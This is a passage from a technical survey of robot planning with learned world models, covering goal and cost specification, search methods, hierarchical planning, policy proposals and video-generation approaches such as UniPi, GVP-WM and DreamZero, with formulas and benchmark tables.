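The remedy was to train the encoder together with a small network that recovers the objects' positions and sizes from the encoder's features. Success rose from 1.1% to 92.4% in four-step plans and from 0% to 62.1% in eight-step plans. On four more common simulated tasks, where the original model already worked fairly well, the gains were only 2 to 4.8 points. In all these tests, the simulator supplied the true positions.

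### Rules about the way to the goal

A cost that compares only the last prediction with a photograph cannot express "do not spill" or "do not hit the other ball". The planner needs a term that covers every step. In one experiment in the same paper, the added network estimates the balls' positions throughout the rollout, and the cost becomes

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖² + λ Σₜ Σⱼ max(0, 2r − dₜⱼ)².

dₜⱼ is the predicted distance between the centres of the red ball and ball j at step t, r is the radius of a ball, and λ sets how much collisions matter. The second term is zero as long as the balls don't overlap.

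With five other balls and the smaller of two training sets, this raised the share of collision-free runs from 78.4% to 88.3%. The success rate rose only from 48.8% to 49.1%, because the red ball ended farther from the target on average. In the other five settings, it rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. A rule against spilling could take the same form, but it would need a network trained to detect spilled liquid in the predicted features, and those features would have to contain enough information to show it.

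*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that uses language and vision-language models to turn an instruction into explicit requirements about time and place for a motion planner. The requirements can include visiting one place before another, which a score for the final state cannot capture.

### Goals in words

A goal is easier to give as a sentence than as a photograph, but a sentence has no visual features to compare with those of a predicted image. The Grounded World Model of Li and colleagues avoids this problem by predicting in the feature space of a model already trained to find videos that match a text.

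The planner draws the robot's future positions for each candidate movement as five simple images, with everything except the robot left black. From these and the current camera image, the world model predicts the features of the video that would result. A frozen part of the retrieval model, B, then turns the predicted video and the instruction into vectors of equal length, and the cost is

C = −cos(B(predicted video), B(instruction, current image)).

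The cosine is highest when the vectors point in the same direction, so the planner picks the movement whose predicted video best matches the sentence. Training the world model requires recordings of robot movements but no text, and the instruction affects only how the planner scores the predicted videos.

Li and colleagues first tested this in WISER, a simulated tabletop with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction names a cube and a destination, and identifying them often requires general knowledge about animals, landmarks or food. The 288 test tasks had new pictures and new wording, but used the same 12 motions as the training tasks. The planner chose among 12 recorded motions every 20 steps. It succeeded in 87% of the tasks, while ten robot policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. Those policies often moved correctly but chose the wrong cube or destination.

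WISER is close to a multiple-choice test, so it measures whether the cost function captures the instruction much more than whether the planner can find a movement. The result also depends heavily on the retrieval model. Given the true future video instead of the predicted one, the planner reached 93% with the eight-billion-parameter model, 33% with a two-billion-parameter version, and 0% with an older type of video encoder. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that language goals work only if the features preserve the distinctions the language refers to.

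Li and colleagues then trained the model on larger robot datasets and gave it 14 instructions in a realistic simulator, with five trials each. A separate system proposed 16 movements at a time without reading the instruction. The planner succeeded in all 70 trials from the main camera position and 65 of 70 from the opposite side. All five failures were on the same instruction, so the trials are closer to 14 different tests than to 70.

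V-JEPA 2-AC received a goal photograph and the same candidates, and succeeded in 25 of the 70 trials. In the other 45 it chose the wrong object or destination. The problem with feature distances could explain these failures, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two models make different predictions and only the Grounded World Model had simulated images in its training data.

On a real Franka arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 trials with instructions such as "pick up the tool used to clean shoes". A modular system that uses a large vision-language model to interpret the instructions completed 52. Each trial covered either a pick or a placement, so a person had again divided the task into stages, this time in words. Other software found the grasps and collision-free paths.

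In a pushing test, the planner had less help and had to search the table, starting from random guesses, for a movement that would push the named cube. The cost function identified the right cube every time, and no other cube ever moved, but the planner found a push that moved the named cube at least 3 cm in only 153 of 300 trials.

Words specify positions and angles less precisely than photographs do. An instruction can include a prohibition, but it works only if the predicted video shows the violation and the retrieval model detects it. None of the 12 instructions used on the real robot included a prohibition.

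### Learned sub-goals and judges

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy et al., 2026) turns a sentence into a series of sub-goals. Its model, LAGO, learns from demonstrations to predict the features of a scene at a given fraction of the way through a task. For four sub-goals, it predicts the features at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The cost for each sub-goal is based on roughly the smallest distance between the rollout and that sub-goal at any step, so the plan does not have to meet the sub-goals on a fixed schedule. LAGO also predicts the sub-goals again each time it replans, so after a failed grasp the robot need not move on without the object, as V-JEPA 2-AC's schedule allows.

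In long navigation tasks with curved paths around hazards, LAGO succeeded more than twice as often as a policy trained to copy the same demonstrations. However, Li and colleagues report that it needs thousands of these demonstrations per environment, each with a description in words. *FF-JEPA* (2026) also learns sub-goals from demonstrations, without a goal photograph, and has preliminary results on Push-T. Both methods weaken the separation between the model and the goal, because a new kind of task may require new demonstrations.

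A planner can also use a learned judge to compute the cost, which is the negative of the judge's score. The judge may be a classifier trained on examples of success, a reward network like UniSim's, or a vision-language model that ranks predicted futures. It can count either cup as a success if its examples include both, and it can check every predicted frame for spills, but it still can't detect a force that the prediction doesn't represent.

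These scores can be noisy and hard to optimize, according to Barbeau and colleagues. LAGO did better than several vision-language reward models, including one used with a planner that had the true dynamics of the environment. That planner made no prediction errors, so its weakness must have come from the score or the search. Scoring with a large model is also slow. In the modular system that Li and colleagues tested, one call to a remote vision-language model typically took 6 seconds. At that speed, scoring the 8,000 candidates that V-JEPA 2-AC tried for each action would take more than 13 hours if they were scored one at a time.

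### How arbitrary were the tested goals?

All these planners accept goals that nobody specified during training, but researchers have tested only a narrow range.

| Planner | Goals tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Random goal images in six simulated environments | Starting states and goals, and sometimes the maze layout or block shape |
| Navigation World Models | A photograph of a place about two seconds away | The particular route |
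| V-JEPA 2-AC | Reaching, and grasping, moving or placing a cup or box | The laboratories and objects |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Pick-and-place, opening and closing drawers | The surroundings and objects |
| Grounded World Model, WISER | Putting a named cube in a named place | The pictures, colours and wording |
| Grounded World Model, real robot | Picking up or placing a described object | The camera position, objects and wording |

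There is fairly good evidence for new objects, rooms and descriptions, but much less for new kinds of movement. WISER reused its training motions by design, and V-JEPA 2-AC was tested on basic skills with the same type of arm as in its training data. Ebert and colleagues' robot went a little further by folding shorts after training only on towels, though both tasks involve folding cloth.

Every goal in the table specifies where the robot or an object should end up. None sets a grip strength, a level of liquid in a glass, or a requirement that an object arrive undamaged. The bouncing-ball experiment added a rule about what happens on the way, but its designers knew the rule in advance and wrote the cost for it by hand.

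## Searching for the actions: method, horizon and computing budget

Once the model and the cost function are fixed, the planner has to decide which action sequences to try, how many, and how far ahead to predict. These decisions can matter as much as the model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raised success in a simulated maze from 67.6% to 89.1% by changing only how the planner searched, and planning took about a 26th of the computation.

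### Three ways to search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and discards the rest. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all of them, but gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. If candidate i has actions aᵢ and cost Cᵢ, the new plan is

a = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−Cᵢ/λ).

λ, known as the temperature, sets how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises. In the example of the gripper on a rail, the planner sampled moves of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 15 cm toward a goal at 10 cm. With λ = 2, the moves of 8 and 12 cm each get a weight of 0.37, the moves of 5 and 15 cm each get 0.08, and the move of 2 cm gets 0.02. The weighted average is 9.8 cm, close to the 10 cm that CEM found by averaging the best two. A very large λ would give all five moves nearly the same weight and return about 8.4 cm, whatever the goal.

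CEM and MPPI need only a score for each candidate plan, so they work with any model and any scoring function. They require one rollout per candidate in every round. They also average plans, which can produce a bad plan when there are two good routes. If a post stands between the gripper and the goal, and the best candidates pass it 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right, their average runs into the post. After more rounds CEM usually settles on one side, though not necessarily the better one.

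Gradient descent improves a plan instead of sampling new ones. The world model is a neural network, so the planner can calculate how the cost would change if it changed each action slightly. It then adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers the cost:

a ← a − η ∂C/∂a,

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the cost on the rail is the squared distance from 10 cm and the planner starts with a move of 2 cm. The slope is −16, so with η = 0.1 the move becomes 3.6 cm. Each further adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after ten the move is 9.1 cm. An adjustment takes one rollout and one pass backward through it, and it changes every action in the plan together. This is the kind of search LeCun had in mind when he wanted every module to be differentiable.

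Gradient descent only works where the cost has a useful slope. If the gripper is 10 cm from a cup, moving it slightly left or right leaves the cup where it is, so the part of the cost that depends on the cup doesn't change. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWAM* that contact also changes how the scene responds, so two nearly identical movements can have very different results. Sampling has a similar problem, because if no candidate touches the cup, they all leave it in the same place and CEM has little basis for choosing between them. Liu and colleagues observed that gradient descent can also keep lowering the predicted cost after real progress has stopped.

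### How far ahead to predict

With 10 options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of 5 steps and 10 billion sequences of 10 steps. Real robots choose from a continuous range, but the search grows in a similar way. A planner choosing 25 movements has to find 50 numbers for a simulated pusher that takes two numbers per movement, and 350 for a two-armed robot that takes 14.

CEM can handle this when similar actions have similar results, because mediocre candidates then show roughly where better ones are. It works poorly when one wrong step spoils the plan. If only one of the 100,000 five-step sequences works, a random batch of 300 contains it about 0.3% of the time, and the other candidates don't indicate where to find it.

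Prediction errors grow with the horizon too. Suppose the model adds an error of ε at each step, and each step multiplies the error already present by L. After T steps, the total can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.5 cm and L = 1.2, this is 3.7 cm after 5 steps and 13 cm after 10. Errors grow like this when a block is pushed slightly off-centre, because it turns and the next push lands even farther from where it should. If L is 0.8, as when a wall guides the block back into line, the error never exceeds 2.5 cm. Replanning corrects the starting point, but the planner still ranks its candidates by the end of the rollout, where the errors are largest.

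A short horizon avoids both problems but fails on tasks that first require moving away from the goal, like fetching the cup in the three-photograph example. Such tasks are common. *H-JEPA* measured how steadily the feature distance to the goal fell during expert demonstrations in four simulated environments. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means the distance fell at every step, so even expert routes included stretches where it stalled or rose. A planner that requires immediate progress would reject those stretches.

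Planning toward distant goals can also fail for reasons that no search will fix. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that planning toward goals forty steps away failed in 38–52% of trials in the Cup environment and 41–76% in Cliff, depending on the method used to keep the model from collapsing. The paper traces the failures to the features, which mix tipped cups with upright ones. If a tipped cup lies close to the goal in feature space, trying more candidate action sequences makes the planner more likely to find one that tips the cup.

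### LeWorldModel: making each prediction cheap

A planner can also afford a wider search if each rollout costs less. LeWorldModel, the small model that Hu and colleagues modified to improve its feature distances, was designed with this in mind. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder of about 5 million parameters and a predictor of about 10 million together, from raw images and actions, in a few hours on one graphics card. The training loss is

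L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the error in predicting the next image's features. The second prevents collapse, and here λ is its weight instead of a temperature. SIGReg projects Z, the features of a batch of images, onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any projection that doesn't look like a standard bell curve. If the encoder gave every image the same vector, each projection would be a single spike and the penalty would be large.

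LeWorldModel represents a whole image with one vector of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses one vector per patch, about 200 times as many vectors. On Push-T, the planner runs 30 rounds of CEM with 300 candidates each, or 9,000 rollouts per plan, in under a second. Maes and colleagues report planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. *Causal-JEPA* instead reduces the number of features by describing a scene as a set of objects. It plans about as well as patch-based models with 1% as many features.

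The planner makes five predictions in sequence, each covering five actions, so its horizon is 25 actions. Maes and colleagues took each goal from a recording, 25 steps after the starting image, and allowed 50 actions to reach it. On Push-T and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, LeWorldModel beat both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier model also trained from scratch. On Cube, in which an arm moves a cube, DINO-WM was slightly better, and on the simple Two-Room maze LeWorldModel came last. But when LeWorldModel and DINO-WM were given the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel clearly won on both Cube and Push-T, because it could try enough additional plans to make up for any advantage DINO-WM's features had.

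All of these results come from simulation, and the Cube scores need careful interpretation. The original success criterion checks only the cube's position. Fu and colleagues found that a robot that did nothing met it in 42.7% of episodes, because the cube was often already close enough to its target. When the gripper also had to be in the right place, this rate fell to 2.7%.

LeWorldModel shows that pretraining is unnecessary for a simple scene that engineers can record thousands of times. Maes and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment, on 10,000 to 20,000 episodes from that environment. Even in these environments, pretrained features kept some details better. On Cube, a small network could recover the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis from DINOv2's features with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.21 from LeWorldModel's.

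Planning is much harder in varied scenes. In the H-JEPA experiments, LeWorldModel scored zero at planning after training on Droid, the real robot recordings used for V-JEPA 2-AC. The background differs between recordings but hardly changes within one, so the easiest way to predict the next features is to encode the background and ignore the arm. Differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in the features, compared with 28% on Cube. The remedy was an extra loss that makes a small network infer the robot's action from two successive feature vectors, which is impossible if the features omit the arm.

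With this loss, the model followed the expert's path more closely than two world models with frozen encoders, and used far less computation. But the test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and no robot carried out the planned paths. The two other models also ran at a lower frame rate, on only 15 clips. Pretraining on video may still help in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Maes and colleagues suggest it to reduce the data each environment requires.

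### Planning at several levels

A planner can divide its search into two levels. The upper level predicts in large steps and chooses a series of intermediate states. The lower level then looks for actions that lead to the first of these states.

This makes the search much smaller. With 10 options per step, a flat search over eight steps has 100 million possible sequences. If the upper level instead chooses two large moves, each covering four steps, from 10 options apiece, there are 100 possible sequences at that level and 10,000 at the lower level for the first four steps. This works only if one of the large moves leads somewhere useful, which isn't guaranteed because 10 large moves can't represent all 10,000 ways of taking four small steps.

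*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* used a two-level planner, HWM, to place cups and boxes with a real robot arm. Both levels of HWM use the same features, whereas each level of H-JEPA has its own. In H-JEPA, LeWorldModel is the bottom level. Each higher level encodes every second state from the level below and compresses the actions between those states into one "macro-action", so one prediction at the third level covers four at the first.

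The top level uses gradient descent to find the macro-actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal, measured in that level's features. The first state on the predicted path becomes the goal for the level below, and this repeats down to the bottom level, which finds the robot's actual movements. The robot executes some of these movements, observes the scene, and plans again from the top level.

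The upper levels learn to leave out what they can't predict. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Its legs move back and forth many times while its position changes slowly, so the exact pose of the legs is nearly impossible to predict far ahead. The robot's position remains easy to recover from the upper levels' features, while the pose becomes harder. This suits the task because the goal specifies only where the robot should be.

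To test how much the top level's features contribute on their own, the H-JEPA team measured the distance to the goal in those features but searched with only the bottom level's predictions. The table compares this with searching at every level, on 50 AntMaze tasks with three training runs.

| Levels in the model | Search at the bottom level, cost from the top level | Search at every level |
|---|---|---|
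| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18.0% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 63.3% |

In the three-level model, the big gain came from combining better features with a divided search. Better features alone barely helped, and a three-level version of HWM, which divides the search but shares one set of features, succeeded only a little over half as often as H-JEPA. The drop of 10 points from three levels to four could be due to chance, because each model had only three training runs.

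AntMaze is an unusually favourable case. Fast and slow movements are less distinct in the manipulation tasks, so the upper levels left out little there, and measuring the cost in their features gave no clear benefit. H-JEPA still outperformed a single level on Cube. On Push-T, two levels matched or beat one, but three did badly, probably because Push-T's recordings are short and a three-level model needs long clips, which left it only 58% of the data LeWorldModel was trained on in each pass.

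H-JEPA's search is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues ran one trained model three times on the same 50 AntMaze tasks, changing only the random actions that started the search. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and between them solved 46 of the 50. So the model was good enough to solve nearly all the tasks, but a typical search missed many. Starting the bottom level with five times as many candidates didn't help. Success averaged 70% over three more runs, compared with 72% before.

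### Starting from a policy's proposals

A planner can use better starting points instead of adding random ones. IRASim, for example, ranked movements proposed by a separate diffusion policy. LeWAM combines the policy and the world model in one network of about 17 million parameters, and both train a shared encoder. The world model predicts the next features from the robot's actions, while the policy uses the goal image and the time remaining to turn random noise into a likely series of actions.

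LeWAM generates different proposals from different noise, which avoids averaging two routes. Fu and colleagues trained LeWAM and a version that always predicts a single, average action on a maze in which half of the demonstrations went through an upper door and half through a lower one. LeWAM used both doors. The single-action version mostly chose the lower door and sometimes hit the wall.

To build a candidate plan, LeWAM proposes ten actions, predicts the result of the first five, and makes its next proposal from that predicted result. It then refines all the candidates together by gradient descent, with a small penalty for moving far from the original proposals. The robot executes the first five actions of the best plan before planning again. On Push-T, success stopped rising after five refinement steps, and more than eight candidates brought no consistent gain.

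Fu and colleagues compared this method, LeWAM, with LeWorldModel and CEM in ten simulated environments. Except in Two-Room, the goal was again 25 steps away and the robot had 50 actions to reach it. LeWAM raised average success from 50.9% to 93.5% overall, and from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact. CEM hardly worked on some of these tasks. In Transport, a two-armed task, CEM succeeded in 2.8% of trials, doing nothing in 3.3% and LeWAM in 83.3%. In ToolHang, CEM succeeded in 35.4%, doing nothing in 22.7% and LeWAM in 94.7%.

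Fu and colleagues then moved the goal farther along the recordings in four of the environments.

| Task | Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 68.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| Push-T | LeWAM | 94.7% | 60.7% | 43.3% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 100% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Cube | LeWAM | 100% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window, buttons) | LeWorldModel | 44.7% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
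| Scene (cube, drawer, window, buttons) | LeWAM | 82.7% | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Puzzle (linked buttons) | LeWorldModel | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Puzzle (linked buttons) | LeWAM | 74.0% | 14.0% | 3.3% |

At 100 steps, the averages are 10.9% for LeWorldModel and 46.2% for LeWAM. Much of that difference comes from Cube. On Puzzle, where the robot has to press buttons in the right order, the proposals hardly help once the goal is far away.

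LeWAM also plans 32.3 times as fast as LeWorldModel with CEM. On the same type of graphics card, it averaged 52.5 plans per second over the four tasks, compared with 1.62 for LeWorldModel. One plan took about 20 milliseconds instead of 400 to 770.

These comparisons change the training, the policy and the search together, so they don't show which change caused the difference in results. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the design choices behind such planners. Fu and colleagues ran two tests on LeWAM that partly separate the causes.

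Without any search, LeWAM's policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials on the four tasks with goals 25 steps away. Adding search raised this to 91.5%. Search helped most on Push-T, by 13.4 percentage points, and made almost no difference on Cube and Puzzle. Most of LeWAM's lead on these tasks therefore comes from its policy.

In the other test, they removed the policy and planned with CEM, using only LeWAM's predictions. Success on Cube was 86.0%, above LeWorldModel's 63.8%, so training the encoder together with a policy had improved the features or the predictions on that task. On Push-T, success was 84.0%, below LeWorldModel's 92.4%.

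Selecting among proposals helped much more in AntMaze. Liu and colleagues added learned proposals to every level of H-JEPA and used the unchanged world model to choose among them. The table gives averages over three trained models. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Planner in AntMaze | Success | TFLOPs per episode |
|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's own gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal per level, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
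| Best of 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Best of 25 to 100 proposals per level, after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Here the policy alone did worse than the search it replaced, and using the world model to compare its proposals closed the gap. On Cube, a single proposal from the policy solved every task, while H-JEPA's gradient search solved about half. Success on Cube is therefore poor evidence that a planner searches well, because a policy trained on the same recordings can succeed without searching.

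As with IRASim, the proposals limit which goals the planner can reach. LeWAM and CriticJEPA learn to make proposals from recorded movements paired with the states those movements reached, so they can propose movements toward any goal image that resembles the recordings. Fu and colleagues took their test goals from recordings of the same tasks. The gradient adjustments are designed to stay near the proposals, so they can't help much with a goal that requires a new kind of movement.

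No real robot executed a plan made with LeWorldModel, LeWAM or CriticJEPA in these studies. Fu and colleagues ran LeWAM on a real arm, on tasks such as stacking rolls of tape, but the robot followed the policy directly and had no goal image. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. A version with a frozen, pretrained V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32, so pretraining made no clear difference with 100 to 200 demonstrations of each task.

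## Generating the desired future first and recovering the actions

The planners described so far search for actions and predict where they lead. Imagine-then-execute systems instead generate a video of the task being done, then use an inverse-dynamics model to infer the actions from it.

### UniPi: a generated video as the plan

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, introduced UniPi, an early system of this kind. From the current image x₀ and an instruction c, a diffusion model generates H frames:

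x₁, …, x_H ~ ρ(x₁, …, x_H | x₀, c).

A small inverse-dynamics model converts the frames into H actions, and the robot executes all of them without using new camera images. Engineers can train this model separately, even on recordings of clumsy movements.

Ordinary text-to-video generators often let the scene change during a clip. If a block drifts for no reason, the inverse-dynamics model may infer a push that was never needed. Du and colleagues therefore gave the generator the current image as an extra input for every frame. They also had it first generate a few widely spaced frames and then fill in the rest. In a simulated task of placing coloured blocks, these changes raised success from 13.2% to 59.1%, and most of the gain came from training the generator to start at a given image.

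The instructions in this simulator included "put a red block right of a cyan block". The robot had to pick up a white block, dip it in a bowl to colour it, and put it in the right position. Du and colleagues trained UniPi on 70% of the possible instructions and kept the rest for testing. On the new instructions, it completed 60.1% of simple placements and 46.1% of placements relative to another block, compared with 59.1% and 53.2% on instructions from training. The best of four policies that predicted actions directly reached 13.2% and 9.6% on the new instructions.

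In another test, UniPi was trained on ten tasks and tried on three others in the same simulator. It succeeded in 45.7% to 75.5% of attempts, depending on the task, while the best alternatives succeeded in 10.5% to 21.7%.

The evidence from real robots was weaker because no robot followed the videos. Du and colleagues trained the generator on internet images and video, then on about 5,800 robot clips, and used a classifier to check whether the last generated frame showed success. By this measure, 77.1% of the videos succeeded, compared with 72.6% when the generator was trained without the internet data. Generating one detailed video could take a minute, so UniPi didn't replan.

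### Video Language Planning: searching over clips

UniPi generates a single video for the whole task. *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides long tasks into short clips and searches over them. A vision-language model proposes several next steps in words, such as moving one block to a corner, and a video model generates several clips of each step. A second vision-language model estimates from the last frame of each clip how many steps remain until the goal. The planner keeps the clip with the lowest estimate, adds it to the plan and continues from its last frame. It builds several plans in parallel, and every five steps it replaces the worst with a copy of the best.

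The planner searches over instructions and videos, so it still needs a way to recover motor commands. Du and colleagues used a policy that takes the current image and the next frame of the plan and moves the robot toward that frame for a fixed number of steps. In a simulated task of grouping blocks by colour, this policy succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 80% for an inverse-dynamics model that had to get from one frame to the next with a single action.

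More search produced better videos. For videos that started from real images of blocks on a table, the share that ended with the blocks in a line rose from 4% with one clip per step to 56% with the largest search. People judged these videos by eye. The table gives the simulation results for both the videos and the robot.

| Task | Videos that showed success | Runs in which the robot succeeded | Best other method, robot success |
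|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks to an area | 58% | 64% | 22% |
| Group blocks by colour | 98% | 92% | 26% |
| Arrange blocks in a line | 66% | 16% | 4% |

The planner beat every other method on all three tasks. Two thirds of its videos showed a finished line, but the robot made one in only 16% of runs. The two figures don't measure exactly the same plans, because the robot replanned as it went and looked fewer steps ahead. Still, a small mistake in one push can spoil a line.

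*NovaPlan* (2026) follows a similar procedure with newer models. A vision-language model rejects clips that look physically impossible. The system then converts an accepted clip into robot movements by tracking how the object or a hand moves in it. After a failure, the system uses the same procedure to look for a way to recover.

### When no action can produce the video

A video generator may show a success that the robot can't achieve from its present position, as Genie 4 may when its caption describes success. Du and colleagues saw objects in their generated clips appear from nowhere or jump to a new place. The search made this worse because a clip in which the last block teleports to its target scores very well. They therefore discarded any clip that improved the estimate by more than a fixed threshold. This catches large jumps but misses a block that slides slightly too far with every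 push. A low threshold would also discard clips of real progress.

An inverse-dynamics model outputs an action for any pair of images, even when no action could turn the first into the second. Suppose a gripper on a rail can move at most 4 cm per step, and a video shows it at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm. The jump from 1 to 9 cm is impossible. A model trained on real movements might output moves of 1, 4 and 1 cm, which leave the gripper at 6 cm instead of 10 cm.

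### Adjusting the video until a world model can follow it

Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, use the video as a suggestion and let an action-conditioned world model decide what is possible. Their method, GVP-WM, first gives the video generator Wan2.1 the current image and a photograph of the goal, and has it generate the frames in between. It converts those frames into the features used by DINO-WM, then looks for states zₜ and actions aₜ that minimize

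λ_v Σ ‖φ(zₜ) − φ(zₜᵛ)‖² + λ_g ‖z_T − z_g‖² + λ_r Σ ‖aₜ‖²,

subject to zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ).

zₜᵛ is the state shown in the video at step t, z_g is the goal, and f is the world model, which also receives a few earlier states and actions. φ scales each feature vector to length one, so that only its direction matters. The three terms keep the plan close to the video, bring it to the goal and discourage large actions, with weights λ_v, λ_g and λ_r. The constraint requires every state to follow from the one before it according to the world model.

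In the rail example, the world model would predict that no action moves the gripper more than 4 cm. If the plan has to end at 10 cm, the feasible plan closest to the video passes through 3 and 7 cm instead of 1 and 9, with moves of 3, 4 and 3 cm.

The planner starts from the states in the video and adjusts states and actions together by gradient descent. The penalty for violating the world model's dynamics starts small and grows during the search. The early plan therefore already resembles a route to the goal, and the rest of the search tries to make it feasible. An ordinary gradient search changes only the actions, so its first rollout may end far from the goal.

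Ziakas and colleagues compared GVP-WM with an inverse-dynamics model that copied the same videos directly, and with CEM, which searched in DINO-WM without a video. They tested all three in simulation on Push-T and Wall, a navigation task, with 50 start-goal pairs per setting.

| Method | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Push-T, 80 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
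| CEM, no video | 74% | 28% | 6% | 92% | 74% |
| Original Wan2.1, copied directly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Original Wan2.1, adjusted | 56% | 12% | 4% | 86% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned Wan2.1, copied directly | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned Wan2.1, adjusted | 80% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| Expert video, copied directly | 52% | 18% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert video, adjusted | 98% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

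Adjusting the videos worked much better than copying them. But on Push-T, planning with the original generator did worse than CEM, which needs no video. Fine-tuning the generator on 100 demonstrations of the task brought the success rate on the shortest Push-T task to 80%, only three more successful trials than CEM. The gain on the longer Wall task, from 74% to 90%, is more convincing. GVP-WM was also faster, averaging 86 seconds of planning per episode on the shortest Push-T task, compared with CEM's 277.

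Copying the expert videos failed in 48% of the shortest Push-T trials, even though the videos came from real runs in the simulator and every movement in them was possible. Impossible frames were therefore not the only problem. A small error in one inferred push can also leave the block out of place for the next.

Poor videos can also hurt the adjusted planner's results. In some of Wan2.1's Push-T videos, the T-shaped block changed shape, and in some Wall videos the agent appeared in two places at once. When Ziakas and colleagues removed the video and started the same optimization from random states, success on the shortest Push-T task was 68%, compared with 56% using the original generator's videos. That difference is only six trials, but it suggests a planner should be able to discard a bad video. These simulated scenes look very different from the web video Wan2.1 was trained on, and Ziakas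 and colleagues expect it to do better on real scenes.

### World-action models

World-action models couple video prediction and action prediction more closely. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds. The first uses UniPi's imagine-then-execute procedure. The second runs the video model only partway and passes its internal features to an action network, which saves time but leaves no video for a person to inspect. The third is a joint model that generates the video and the actions together. The fourth learns to predict video during training but outputs only actions when it controls the robot.

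Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a joint model called DreamZero. It has 14 billion parameters and starts from a Wan video generator. They write its prediction as

p(o, a | h, c, q) = p(o | h, c, q) · p(a | h, o, q),

where o is the future video, a the actions, h the images so far, c the instruction, and q the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The first factor generates a video and the second is an inverse-dynamics model, as in UniPi, but a single network learns both. The instruction c is missing from the second factor, so in this formula it affects the actions only through the video. If the video shows the robot picking up the wrong cup, the actions should pick up the wrong cup too. Ye and colleagues indeed found that DreamZero's actions closely match its videos, and that larger video models gave both better videos and better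 robot performance.

DreamZero generates a short stretch of video and actions, and the robot carries out the actions. The system then replaces the predicted frames in its memory with what the cameras recorded, so errors in the video don't accumulate. Ye and colleagues made the model 38 times faster, so it can produce a new set of actions about seven times a second.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero on real robots with vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies usually built by training a model of images and text to output actions. On new tasks and in new environments, DreamZero's average task progress was more than twice that of the best VLAs. Progress includes credit for partly completed tasks, so DreamZero didn't necessarily finish twice as many. They trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings and found that varied data helped more than the same number of hours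 of repeated demonstrations.

Video without recorded actions also helped. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of another robot, improved DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms, which would raise average progress from 40% to about 57%. In another experiment, 30 minutes of recordings were enough to adapt DreamZero to a robot with a different body.

DreamZero executes the future it generates without comparing it with others. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) can also generate several futures and choose among them. It starts from Cosmos-Predict2, a two-billion-parameter video generator, and treats everything the robot needs as extra frames of video. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has a blank frame, one for the robot's state, three for the current images, one for the actions, one for the predicted state, three for the predicted images and one for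 the value, an estimate of the chance of success. The system fills the action frame with repeated copies of the numbers in the action sequence.

Depending on which frames it receives, the same network can then propose actions from the present, predict the future from the present and the actions, or estimate the value from all three. The training target for the value is γᴴ⁻ᵗR, where R is the result of the attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction), H − t is the number of steps left, and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a success 50 steps away has a value of 0.61.

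When it does not choose among predicted futures, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. On a real two-armed robot, its average score was 93.6%, the highest of the policies compared. To plan, it samples several action sequences, predicts the result of each and executes the one with the highest value. Planning this way raised task completion by 12.5% on average in two difficult real tasks.

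That gain required further training, because a model trained only on demonstrations has few failures to learn from, as with UniSim's reward network. Cosmos Policy trained a copy of the network on recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures. The original network proposed actions, and the retrained copy evaluated them.

### Leaving out the video at run time

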